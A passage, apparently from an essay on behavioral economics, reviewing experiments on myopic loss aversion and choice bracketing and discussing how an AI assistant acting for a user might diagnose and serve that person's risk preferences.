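The comparisons in the last column are loose. The first comes from Thaler and colleagues, who compared yearly with monthly returns. The second comes from Anagol and Gamble (2013), whose random assignment produced unbalanced groups by chance. The third comes from an experiment by Benartzi and Thaler that compared one-year returns with simulated thirty-year returns, a much bigger gap than the one between one year and five.

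Inattention doesn't explain the results. Participants in the weekly group opened 87 percent of the links to their returns and logged in about 61 times over the year, compared with 18 times in the six-month group. The financial crisis doesn't explain them either, at least not directly, because 94 percent of participants had chosen their portfolios by mid-July 2008, two months before Lehman Brothers failed. However, participants in both groups logged in about 16 times without a prompt and saw their current balance each time, so the six-month group, who were supposed to look twice a year, saw how they were doing about every three weeks.

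Participants who saw any history graph put 9 to 11 percentage points more into stocks than those who saw none. Compared with the one-year graph, the five-year graph raised holdings of US stocks by 4.2 points, as Benartzi and Thaler would have predicted, but lowered holdings of international stocks by 6.2 points. Beshears and colleagues suggest that international stocks looked attractive in the one-year graph because of a few very good years, the best of which was twice as good as the best year for US stocks. Averaging over five years made those peaks smaller. Aggregation hides big gains as well as losses, so it may put off people who were attracted by the gains.

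### Finding where the effect disappeared

The year-long experiment differed from the classic one in so many ways that its result was hard to interpret, so in 2013 Beshears and colleagues returned to the Gneezy and Potters bet and changed it step by step. They first confirmed that in a one-hour session, people who saw their results less often took more risk. They then replaced the possible returns of +250 and −100 percent with +25 and −10 percent, keeping the odds and the total dollars at risk the same. In another version, the returns matched the history of the US stock market. In delayed runs of all three versions, one group saw a result each week for three weeks and the other saw only the sum at the end.

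| Possible returns | Results in a one-hour session | Results over three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| +250% or −100% | More risk when seen less often | No effect |
| +25% or −10% | No effect | No effect |
| Like US stock history | No effect | No effect |

Loss aversion does not easily explain the result in the middle row. The total dollars at risk stayed the same, so participants could win or lose nearly the same amounts as in the original bet. Someone who cares only about those amounts should respond to the grouping in much the same way. If the effect really disappeared, the possibility of losing an entire stake must have mattered in a way that the simple theory leaves out.

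The right-hand column matters more for an assistant because the results of its decisions usually arrive days or weeks later. A traveler who books in March may not learn until May whether the cheap ticket was a mistake.

### A larger test

In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) thought that most earlier studies on both sides had too few participants to detect a modest effect. They also pointed out that Beshears and colleagues had made two changes at once in the follow-up, shrinking the returns and letting them compound. Schwaiger and colleagues recruited 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria for an online experiment with the classic bet and five modified versions. In every version, one group decided and received results each round, and the other did so every three rounds.

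The table shows the extra share of its money that the second group invested, after adjusting for differences such as gender and attitude to risk. Cohen's d is the unadjusted difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual investments.

| Possible returns | Rounds | Compounding | Extra share invested, in percentage points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
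| +250% or −100% | 9 | No | 11.6 | 0.45 |
| +230% or −90% | 9 | No | 10.2 | 0.36 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | No | 7.0 | 0.27 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | No | 5.9 | 0.29 |
| +25% or −10% | 9 | Yes | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| +25% or −10% | 30 | Yes | 11.8 | 0.42 |

The effect was statistically significant in all six versions. Schwaiger and colleagues also reran the analysis in 13,824 ways, varying choices such as which participants to exclude and which statistical model to use, and the effect remained significant in 99.8 percent of them. John Beshears, first author of the work they were challenging, accepted their paper as an editor for the journal *Management Science*.

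These are average effects, and they are a weaker guide to what any one person will do. If investments followed a bell curve, a d between 0.27 and 0.45 would mean that a randomly chosen student from the group that decided less often would invest more than one from the other group roughly 58 to 62 percent of the time. If deciding less often had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

The effect looks smaller in some of the more realistic versions, but Schwaiger and colleagues couldn't establish whether it is. They could rule out differences from the classic version larger than a d of about 0.25, so some versions might have only half the original effect. The stakes were also small. In the version with small returns, nine rounds and no compounding, a student could lose at most about two and a half euro cents per round.

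Schwaiger and Hueber (2021), in *Do MTurkers Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, had earlier tested 937 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The classic result appeared only among the more attentive participants, and it didn't appear when the chance of winning rose from one third to one half. Loss aversion can explain this. At even odds, a person with any λ below 2.5 would already accept a single round, so grouping the rounds changes nothing for them. Grouping matters most for bets that a person is only just unwilling to take.

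### What remains unexplained

The two groups of researchers disagree most directly about the compounding bet that returns +25 or −10 percent over nine rounds. Beshears and colleagues found no effect, while Schwaiger and colleagues found an effect of about 8 points. Schwaiger and colleagues' study is the better guide to what happens in a short session because it was larger, and too small a study will often miss a real effect of that size.

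The online experiment by Schwaiger and colleagues doesn't settle what happens with a delay. The median student finished it in ten minutes, so it provides no evidence against the finding that a wait of several weeks removed the effect even for the classic bet. Schwaiger and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from a field experiment by Larson and colleagues (2016), in which professional traders behaved as myopic loss aversion predicts while doing their normal jobs.

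The year-long experiment was also large enough to rule out a gain of more than 3.6 points from less frequent viewing. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference. Participants chose among four funds with real names instead of between one risky bet and cash, and the four changes in information may have interfered with one another. They report no separate tests of these explanations, but later research on what makes people more cautious points to another one.

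### Seeing results or making decisions

In the classic design, the group that sees its results less often also decides less often, and either difference could explain why it takes more risk. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs at least one group that sees every result but can change its bet only occasionally, or one that decides often without seeing each result first.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2004) found in *Myopic Loss Aversion* that changing how often people got feedback was enough to produce the effect. Langer and Weber found in *Does commitment or feedback influence myopic loss aversion?* that how long people were committed to a choice mattered a great deal, that feedback mattered much less, and that the two interacted strongly. Fellner and Sutter concluded in *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* that the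 freedom to change an investment mattered at least as much as feedback.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger ran two large studies for *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, published in 2026 by Netspar, a Dutch research network on pensions. They separately varied how often people saw their results and how often they could revise their investments. They concluded that people took less risk mainly because they could revise their investments more often, rather than because they saw results more often.

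Benartzi and Thaler argued that checking results too often was enough to make investors cautious. Newer evidence suggests that the caution comes mainly from being asked, or allowed, to choose again. Choosing for three rounds at once gives people a reason to think about how all three might turn out, whereas people who choose for one round can easily treat it as the only bet.

The freedom to decide may also explain the result of the year-long experiment. Beshears and colleagues varied how often people looked at their returns, and both groups invested alike. Everyone could change their portfolio on any day of the year, so if that freedom is what makes people cautious, the groups should have been equally cautious. This explanation doesn't cover the follow-up, where the effect disappeared after changes to the size of the returns or the delay.

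### What this suggests about delegation

Nobody in these experiments delegated decisions to an assistant, so any lesson about delegation is an inference. The most direct inference is that a user who must approve every purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet now requires, is in much the same position as the students who decided every round. If the same user approved a season's travel all at once, they would be more likely to think about the season's total and would probably accept somewhat more risk, even with the same information about each ticket.

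If feedback matters little, the assistant can report every wasted ticket the same day and still ask for a decision only a few times a year. This is much better than hiding losses to keep the user calm, and it lets the user notice if the assistant's estimates are wrong.

Commitment is harder to reproduce with an AI assistant. The students who chose for three rounds had to keep their choice for all three. A user who can withdraw approval at any time may treat each loss as a new decision, particularly if the message reporting it includes a cancel button. It isn't clear whether such a user would behave like someone who decides occasionally or someone who decides constantly.

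People may also dislike the arrangement. Charness and Gneezy found that participants would pay for more freedom to change their investments, although they invested less when they had it. Habit is another obstacle. Beshears and colleagues report that Zeisberger, Langer and Weber (2014) changed how often people viewed their investments and found that they tended to keep the level of risk they had chosen before the change. This tendency was stronger than the effect of myopic loss aversion. A traveler who has bought refundable tickets for ten years might keep buying them under any system of approval.

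The experiments also measured a much smaller change than an assistant could cause. Deciding less often moved the students' investments by 6 to 12 percentage points on average, while an assistant that acts on its own calculation could move the traveler from buying no nonrefundable tickets to buying twenty. The experiments are evidence that people accept more risk when they decide on several bets together, but not that people would accept every bet an assistant calculates to be favorable.

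### Bets that grouping makes less attractive

Most of this research repeats one type of favorable bet. A person's real decisions are more varied, and grouping can affect them differently. Beshears and colleagues describe work by Langer and Weber showing that people invest less in bets with a small chance of a large loss when they see the combined returns. Prospect theory predicts this once it includes two features missing from the simple value function. People give too much weight to small probabilities, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before.

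The nonrefundable ticket has roughly that shape, so a real traveler shown the year's distribution might like it less than the simple function implies.

Moher and Koehler (2010), also cited by Beshears and colleagues, found that seeing results less often increased risk-taking only when the bets were identical. The decisions an assistant judges together might be as varied as flights, appliance repairs and a phone contract. If the finding holds more generally, a user may have trouble thinking of such different decisions as one risk, and the assistant would have to show them the combined distribution of outcomes.

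In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler found that many people who turned down a repeated bet described in words accepted it after seeing the probabilities of the possible totals. Researchers later repeated this test online with 144 participants, adding bets that lose money on average, like lottery tickets, and bets in which every outcome is a loss, like the risks that insurance covers.

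Each participant made several choices between a repeated bet and a guaranteed amount. The experimenters described some bets in words, giving the odds and the number of plays, and showed others as a distribution of possible totals. The guaranteed amount was better than the average result of every unfavorable bet and worse than that of every favorable one.

| Type of bet | Certain alternative | Usual choice from a description | Usual choice from the distribution |
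|---|---|---|---|
| Gains on average | Gain $3 | The certain gain | The bet |
| Loses on average | Lose $2 | The bet | The certain loss |
| Only losses | Lose $4 | The bet | The certain loss |

Seeing the totals made people bolder about good bets and more cautious about bad ones. Someone who buys a single lottery ticket can hope to win, but the distribution of totals for several hundred tickets is mostly losses. Only the favorable bets could affect participants' pay, so the choices about losses were hypothetical.

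A second experiment examined why the distribution makes a difference. One of the bets had a 10 percent chance of winning 75 cents and a 90 percent chance of losing one cent, over 90 plays. The average total is a gain of $5.94, and the chance of ending up behind is less than one in a thousand, although the bet sounds at first like one that nearly always loses. Besides the description and the distribution, the researchers tested a third format, which drew every play as a separate block of colored dots. This showed people how many times they would play without adding up the results. The researchers concluded that preferences changed mainly because the outcomes were added up, which altered how much weight people gave to losses. An assistant therefore probably needs to do more than tell its user "you make this choice twenty times a year."

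Insurance differs from the experiment, where the certain loss was smaller than the average loss from the bet. A policy usually costs more than it pays out on average, because insurers have to cover their costs. Suppose a household buys ten appliances and can pay $30 for a warranty on each, against a 5 percent chance of a $300 repair. All ten warranties cost $300, while repairs would average $150. If breakdowns are independent, the chance that repairs would cost more than the warranties is about 9 percent. A person who adds up the totals might well drop these warranties, and would stop buying lottery tickets for the same reason. Fire insurance on the house is different, because one fire could cost more than all their small savings combined.

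### Whether the new choice is better

The experimenters mostly measured how much people invested or which bet they chose. When they called one choice better, they usually meant that it made more money on average. By that standard, the students who received the most feedback did worst in the experiment by Thaler and colleagues. But anyone who takes less of a favorable risk will earn less on average, so the students' lower earnings don't show whether avoiding the losses was worth the money to them.

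A change in choice is more persuasive if it comes after people correct a mistake, such as overestimating the chance of losing. But the display that changes their minds may be incomplete. Benartzi and Thaler left out any total with less than a 1 percent chance, and the later researchers did the same in most of their displays. Under that rule, a display of Samuelson's hundred bets would show no losses.

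Complete and accurate displays of the same information can also lead people to different choices. The one-year and five-year graphs in the mutual fund experiment used the same 37 years of returns. People who saw the five-year graphs bought more US stocks and fewer international ones, but their choices don't show which portfolio suited them better. An assistant has to pick a period when it presents a bundle, and the user's agreement to the result isn't enough to justify that pick.

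It is also unclear why the participants who paid for the freedom to change their investments did so. They may not have foreseen that this freedom would make them invest less, or they may have valued being able to stop more than the extra money they could expect to earn. The amount they later invested is consistent with both explanations.

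## Telling narrow bracketing from a settled preference in one person's choices

Suppose an assistant has seen a person refuse sixty bets like Samuelson's, each an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. The assistant could now accept sixty more as a bundle. Whether the person would approve depends on why they refused, and three explanations fit the sixty refusals equally well.

The person may bracket narrowly. Someone who judges each toss alone refuses it if their loss aversion, λ, is above 2, which is fairly ordinary.

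The person may instead bracket broadly and dislike losses far more. Taken together, the sixty tosses have an average gain of $3,000 and about a 1 in 320 chance of leaving the person behind. The possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, add up to $1.58, and the possible gains add up to $3,001.58. A person who brackets broadly therefore refuses only if their λ is above about 1,900.

The person may instead have no special dislike of losses but a sharply curved utility of wealth, such as the exponential function −e^(−0.005x). They would then refuse whether they were offered one toss or sixty.

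A person might also bracket more than one toss but fewer than sixty, by thinking about a week or a month at a time. A wider bracket requires more loss aversion to explain the same refusals.

| Tosses judged together | Refusing them all implies a λ above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 10 | about 14.5 |
| 20 | about 51 |
| 60 | about 1,900 |

To choose a row, the assistant needs offers that different kinds of people would answer differently. More refusals of the same toss won't help. The table below assumes that nothing else is on offer at the time and that the person sees the sixty tosses as a single distribution of totals.

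| Explanation | All sixty tosses as a package | Even chance of losing $200 or winning $1,000 | Even chance of losing $200 or winning $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing, λ = 2.5 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Broad bracketing, λ = 2,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Curved utility, −e^(−0.005x) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

### What a wrong bracket does to the estimate

A preference learner, a program that uses a person's past choices to estimate what they want, has to assume some bracket before it can estimate λ. If it assumes the wrong one, it will still correctly predict that the person will refuse the next single toss, so an auditor who tests it only on single tosses won't notice the mistake.

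The mistake matters once the assistant faces a new kind of decision. If the person brackets narrowly but the learner assumes they considered all sixty tosses together, it will estimate their λ at above 1,900. The assistant will then turn down a coin toss that risks $100 to win $100,000. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the person considered all sixty together and refused them, but the learner assumes they judged each one alone, it may estimate their λ at only slightly above 2. The assistant will then accept the bundle that the person refused.

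Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, studied bracketing in risky choices, shopping and sharing money. Their sharing experiment shows how pooled data can mislead. Participants made two divisions of money between the same two strangers. In one, they split $16 into $6.80 and $9.20 on average, which suggests that they cared little about equality. But the narrow bracketers, about three quarters of the group, split the $16 almost evenly, at $7.75 and $8.25. The broad bracketers, about a tenth, gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other. In the other division they had given the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each stranger received $14 in total. Both groups wanted equality, but Ellis and Freeman could see this only after working out how each person bracketed.

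### Why curved utility can't explain small refusals

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, uses his calibration theorem to generalize the argument against curved utility as an explanation for the choices of Samuelson's colleague. Suppose a person who maximizes the expected utility of wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. That person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a larger sum, no matter how large the possible win.

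The theorem assumes only that more money is better and that an extra dollar is never worth more than the one before it. Readers can check the result for this bet by hand. Let the last $100 the person owns be worth one unit of utility.

- Because the person refuses the bet, the next $110 is worth at most one unit. They would refuse again if they were $110 richer, so the $110 after that is worth no more than the $100 just below it, which is at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. Since 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11, no prize can be worth more than 11 units.
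- On the way down, each $100 must be worth at least as much as the $110 directly above it. The first ten hundreds are therefore worth at least 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.31 units and so on, for a total of about 14.2.

Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least 14.2 units, and no prize adds more than 11, so the person refuses.

Expected utility theory gives absurd results even if the person refuses a small bet only within a limited range of wealth. Rabin calculates that if someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever they have less than $100,000, the theory implies that with $90,000 they would also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. An assistant with access to the person's accounts could check how much their wealth changed while they kept refusing.

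If an exponential utility function explains why the person refused sixty tosses, then even with the least curved one that fits, they would refuse any coin toss that could lose them $145, whatever the prize. If the person owns shares or has ever left a secure job for a better one, the assistant can reject this explanation.

Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, replied that Rabin's argument works against only one version of expected utility, in which utility depends on total final wealth. If utility instead depends on income, meaning the gain or loss itself, someone who has become $110 richer still starts the next bet from zero, so we can't infer from their refusals how they value larger sums. Cox and Sadiraj constructed utility functions of income under which a person refuses the bet of losing $100 or winning $110 but accepts sensible large bets. Simple loss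 aversion can produce the same pattern. A person with a λ of 1.2 refuses that bet but would risk $1,000 for any prize above $1,200.

Their reply is correct, but it doesn't save curved utility of wealth as an explanation of the sixty refusals. They grant that the theorem has consequences for the version based on wealth if people refuse small bets as Rabin supposes. If utility depends on income instead, the assistant still has to find out whether the person is thinking of the income from one toss, a month of tosses or all sixty, which is again a question of bracketing.

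### Tests that reveal the bracket

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, proved that a person's choices can't distinguish narrow from broad bracketing if, and only if, the person's preferences are additive, meaning that the value of a total is the sum of the values of its parts. A person who cares only about the average outcome has additive preferences, and so does a person with exponential utility, as long as the risks are independent. An assistant doesn't need to know how these people bracket, because they would make the same choices either way.

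Other people's choices can show that they bracket narrowly. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated and extended an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which participants make two choices presented together. One is between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25 percent chance of winning £10. The other is between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £10.

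Many people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. Together, those choices give them a 25 percent chance of winning £2.40 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices would give them a 25 percent chance of winning £2.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.50, which is 10 pence better in either case. Economists call the worse pair dominated, and nobody who wanted more money and looked at the totals would choose it.

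With real money at stake, 28 percent of the 53 people in the laboratory chose the dominated pair. In a survey of the American public with larger, imaginary sums, 66 percent did. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed people the four combinations with the amounts already added up, the shares fell to zero in the laboratory and 6 percent in the survey.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that a pair like this exists for any narrow bracketer who would pay more to avoid a given risk at some levels of gain or loss than at others. The person pays for safety in the choice where it costs more and gambles in the one where it costs less. Doing the reverse would leave them with the same risk and more money. The researchers calculated from their survey that a single pair of choices could lead a typical person to give up about $183 this way.

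But a dominated pair isn't perfect evidence. In another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples, participants could refuse an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, then risk losing $1,000 instead of accepting a sure loss of $500. About half chose this dominated pair, but so did 29 percent of those who saw the combined totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for this.

They estimated that people made about 89 percent of the survey choices with narrow brackets. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is surely false. A separate calculation without that assumption also put a low limit on how common broad bracketing could be. In two of the survey groups, broad bracketers could have made at most a third of the choices, whatever their mix of preferences.

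The test is still a weak way to diagnose an individual. Choosing the dominated pair is good evidence that somebody didn't bracket broadly. But when real money was at stake, most people in the laboratory chose one of the other three combinations, and we can tell little from those choices about how they bracketed.

Ellis and Freeman designed an experiment that can also show that someone isn't bracketing narrowly. Their risk experiment had 99 participants, who divided tokens between assets that paid out on different rolls of a die. One decision had two parts:

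- In the first part, they divided 10 tokens between an asset that paid $1 per token on a roll of 1 to 3 and one that paid $1.20 per token on a roll of 4 to 6.
- In the second, they divided 16 tokens between two assets that each paid $1 per token, one on the low rolls and one on the high.

A cautious broad bracketer puts all 10 tokens from the first part on the high rolls, where they earn more, and offsets the risk by putting 14 of the 16 tokens from the second part on the low rolls, which guarantees $14. The most common choice was to spread the tokens within each part, putting 4 of the 10 and 8 of the 16 on the low rolls. It paid $12 or $15.20, an average of $13.60, so it was riskier than the guaranteed $14 and paid less on average. Only one participant came close to the $14 solution.

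To test for narrow bracketing, Ellis and Freeman repeated some parts, either alone or alongside a different part. A narrow bracketer should divide the tokens the same way each time. In one such comparison, 54 of the 99 participants made exactly the same choice both times.

Across all three experiments, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of people, broad bracketing 13 percent, and something in between 6 percent. They left about 7 percent unclassified. They assigned labels by best fit, even when the fit was loose. On a stricter test that allowed only small slips, 40 to 43 percent of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and at most 16 percent with broad bracketing. A 2020 draft of the paper gives the number of people in each experiment, and its overall shares are within about a percentage point of the published ones.

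| Best description | Risk | Sharing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 77 | 76 | 68 |
| Broad | 3 | 10 | 28 |
| In between | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Broad bracketing was much more common in the shopping experiment, where participants' earnings depended on a known formula and there was a correct answer. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may be more likely to combine choices when they see them as a problem to solve than when they are asked what they like. Each experiment had different participants, so the comparison doesn't show that any one person brackets differently in different tasks. Still, an assistant shouldn't assume that someone who plans a grocery budget as a whole thinks about risk in the same way.

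A person can look at all the parts of a decision without combining them. When Ellis and Freeman encouraged online participants to examine both parts, more of them did so, but the rate of broad bracketing hardly changed.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann's test is probably the easiest for an assistant to copy. They asked online workers how much extra pay they would need to decode 30 sequences of letters instead of 15. One group saw the total work and pay for each option. The other group saw that 15 sequences were required and chose whether to do 15 more. The two groups had the same options, but in one scenario the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the extra work and the second wanted $2.07. The second group apparently overlooked how tired they would be after the required work. Combining the two amounts of work only meant adding 15 and 15, so Fallucchi and Kaufmann concluded that the second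 group was making a mistake, not sensibly avoiding the effort of combining them.

### How large λ usually is

If the person does bracket narrowly, the assistant still needs to estimate their loss aversion, λ, and researchers disagree about the typical value. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. A smaller meta-analysis by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) found an average of 1.31, and only 6 of its 19 studies found significant loss aversion. Yechiam and Zeif estimated λ at 1.07 for symmetric bets, in which the possible gains and losses are the same size.

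Part of the disagreement is about how to measure λ. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, criticize a common method that offers people a list of bets with the same gain and different losses. In one such list, each bet has an even chance of winning $100 or losing a set amount, which is $10, $25, $50 or $100 depending on the bet. Researchers estimate λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss the person refuses. Because most of the losses are smaller than the gain, careless refusals look like strong loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that someone who answered at random would appear to have a λ of 3.47.

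The order of the bets can matter too. In a list with prizes of $6, the average λ was 1.59 when the losses increased steadily and 1.32 when they came in random order. Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies that gave about 2,000 participants symmetric bets in random order. The average λ was 1.16 for losses of around $40 and 1.54 for losses of around $100. An assistant therefore shouldn't apply a λ measured on a $200 plane ticket to a $5 delivery fee.

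All of these averages are below 2, although the one from Brown and colleagues only just is. A person with an average λ would therefore accept Samuelson's bet even when judging it alone, so someone who has refused it sixty times isn't average in this respect. An assistant that used 1.955 for everyone would accept all sixty new tosses even if it judged them one by one, and would wrongly conclude that this person wanted it to.

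An average can also hide people with opposite attitudes. Zeif and Yechiam point out that one person with a λ of 2 and another with a λ of 0.5 have an average of 1.25, which looks like mild loss aversion even though their attitudes cancel out. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues reported that around half of Americans give losses less weight than gains (they are "loss tolerant") and that many of these people accept bets that lose money on average.

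Bundling has the opposite effect on people like this, so an assistant that bundles would take fewer risks for them. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would accept an even chance of losing $150 or winning $100, although the bet loses $25 on average, but would refuse three such bets judged together.

### Diagnosing one person

Population figures can help an assistant decide which explanation to test first, but they can't show which one is correct for the person it works for. Personal details don't help much either. Rabin and Weizsäcker compared people by gender, age, race, income, education and mathematical skill, and estimated that no more than 22 percent of any group bracketed broadly. People with better mathematical skills were not significantly more likely to do so.

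The sixty tosses are a fairly easy case, because broad bracketing would require an absurdly high λ. The traveler who always buys refundable tickets is harder to diagnose. If the traveler judges each ticket alone, these purchases imply a λ above 1.8. If they consider all twenty tickets together and expect cancellations to be independent, the purchases imply a λ above about 10, which points toward narrow bracketing. But if they allow for the one year in twenty when every trip is canceled, a λ above about 2.6 is enough to explain the purchases. The traveler may have considered the whole year and reached a reasonable conclusion.

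A refusal may also have nothing to do with the size of the gains and losses. Doing nothing is usually the easiest response to an offer, and some people distrust the offer or object to gambling. The assistant can ask about these possibilities directly, preferably using the real decision instead of an imaginary coin toss, since people may bracket differently in different settings. For the sixty tosses, it could ask:

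1. "When you said no, did you know there would be more of these?" Someone who expected only one toss can't have been judging sixty.
2. "Here is everything the sixty could add up to, including the unlikely losses. Would you take them as a package?" A yes is evidence of narrow bracketing. A no makes it less likely, but the person may still be thinking about one toss at a time.
3. "Would you risk $100 if the prize were $20,000?" If the answer is still no, the person probably has a reason other than ordinary loss aversion, such as a rule against gambling.
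4. "Can you think of anything that would make many of these go wrong at once?" The person may know about a shared risk that the assistant has missed.
5. "If you lost $100 this week, what would you have to give up?" If the answer is a missed bill, the assistant shouldn't treat the refusal as a bracketing mistake.

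## Deciding which of the person's preferences to serve

Suppose the assistant has asked its questions and the answers are clear. The person would turn down Samuelson's bet each time someone offered it, but would accept a hundred of these bets together, having seen what they add up to. If the offers arrive one by one, the assistant can't respect both preferences. If it refuses every bet, the person misses out on the hundred bets they would rather have, and if it accepts every bet, it does what they say they don't want a hundred times.

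### The case for the bundle

Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, side with the preference for the bundle. They argue that people who judge risks one at a time do badly by their own goals, because they give up more money than they realize and remove less risk than they think. Like Thoma, they treat each small risk as one of thousands in a lifetime. They argue that people who considered their decisions together would be nearly risk neutral about everything except very large stakes, without changing how they feel about risk.

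Some people refuse bets because they misjudge the odds. Rabin and Bazerman note that when Benartzi and Thaler showed students the possible totals of 150 small bets, the share who accepted rose from 49 to 90 percent. The students had, on average, put the chance of losing any money at 1 in 4, when it was 1 in 300. This is good evidence for serving the preference people have once they know the odds.

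They also warn managers about dominated pairs of choices, like those in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment. A manager takes an even chance of $64 million or $78 million over a sure $70 million, then turns down an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. The opposite choices would have given an even chance of $64 million or $80 million. An assistant can fix this kind of inconsistency without deciding how cautious its user should be.

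The advice to be nearly risk neutral is harder to accept. Rabin and Bazerman open with a coin toss that wins $1,100 or loses $1,000. Someone with a λ of 2.5 would need about sixty of these tosses before the bundle looked worth taking. Even then, they would have about a 35 percent chance of losing money overall and about a 5 percent chance of losing more than $10,000. With a thousand tosses, the chance of losing money overall falls to about 7 percent, but few people take a thousand risks of that size. The advice is much better for small stakes with a large average gain, like the traveler's tickets.

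Rabin and Bazerman make exceptions for losses that would change a person's life and for risks that tend to go wrong together. They are less sure about feelings, and concede that buying full insurance on a rental car may not be a mistake for a driver who would otherwise be miserable for a whole vacation. They suggest that the driver first try thinking about what a loss would change, such as what the driver could no longer buy.

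### Removing loss aversion altogether

Bundling keeps the person's dislike of losses and changes only the group of decisions it applies to. An assistant could go further and remove the dislike, using a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for surveys about health. The assistant would fit prospect theory to the person's past choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a loss-aversion coefficient λ, and weights that describe how the person distorts probabilities. It would then keep the utilities, set λ to 1, replace the weights with the true probabilities, and choose the option with the highest expected utility.

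The two methods can disagree. Suppose someone values money at face value, except that they weigh losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.5). They have accepted the hundred bets and could add one more, with an even chance of winning $15,000 or losing $10,000. If the assistant applies their own λ to the total, the extra bet lowers the value of the bundle from about 5,000 to about 3,750, so the assistant should decline it. If the assistant "debiases" them by setting λ to 1, the bet raises the value from 5,000 to 7,500, and the assistant would accept a bet the person dislikes even after adding everything up.

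Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, asks whether debiasing people's choices with prospect theory merely helps them reach their own ends. To claim that it does, whoever corrects the choices must know the person's ends and a better way of reaching them than the person's own. Thoma argues that debiasing with prospect theory meets neither requirement, even if prospect theory describes people's choices well and expected utility is the right standard of rationality.

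A person's choices alone don't reveal their ends. Two people can make identical choices about money, so that the same model fits both, even though one cares only about the money and the other also cares about the chance of coming out without a loss. The fitted utilities then leave out something the second person wants. Similarly, λ might measure a distortion that the word "loss" produces, or it might measure how much losses really matter to the person. The method assumes that it measures a distortion.

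Even if a utility function perfectly fits the choices of someone who cares only about outcomes, it might not show how much they value each one. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally and can have either 47 cookies for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100. He takes the 47, and would still take the certain option if it were only 45. A cousin who values cookies the same way takes the gamble. Neither seems irrational. They want the same thing but go about getting it differently. Expected utility theory can represent them both, but only by giving the Cookie Monster a curved utility function, which then reflects his caution as well as how much he values cookies.

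If the Cookie Monster and his cousin are both reasonable, an assistant that makes the Cookie Monster's choices the way his cousin would replaces one acceptable way of pursuing cookies with another, which is no improvement. Debiasing does the same to anyone who would still be cautious after careful thought, because it treats all of their loss aversion and probability weighting as a failed attempt to be risk neutral.

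This argument supports a person's caution about a total more than it supports refusing each bet. Suppose the Cookie Monster gives extra weight to worse outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows, by raising each probability to whatever power makes him indifferent between the gamble and 45 certain cookies. Offered five of these choices together, he would take the five gambles over 235 certain cookies. He is as cautious as before, but his caution now applies to a larger total. So an assistant can accept everything Thoma says about reasonable caution and still think that a wider bracket would serve this person better.

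Thoma prefers a smaller correction. If someone's choices violate expected utility theory, the assistant should look for the expected utility model that fits those choices most closely. This respects caution better, but it can go badly wrong with small bets. If the assistant fitted a model only to sixty refusals of Samuelson's bet, leaving out the person's wealth, it would also refuse any coin toss that could lose $145, however large the prize. Adding the person's larger decisions would make the utility curve straighter and the model nearly risk-neutral about small bets again, so the result depends heavily on which choices are included.

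Bleichrodt and colleagues offered their method as a quick substitute for talking to people. When there was time, they preferred to have an interviewer go back over inconsistent choices with the person. An assistant can usually do that, so it should rarely guess what the person prefers.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

The economist Robert Sugden objects to any attempt to work out what a person would choose without their biases. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden 2022) gives the example of someone who unexpectedly wins a prize and can take either €100 or a gamble with equal chances of €250 and nothing. They can think of both sums as gains, or they can think of the €100 as already theirs and the gamble as risking it. Many people would gamble under the first description but not under the second. Sugden says it is a mistake to ask which description is correct, just as it is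 with a drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces.

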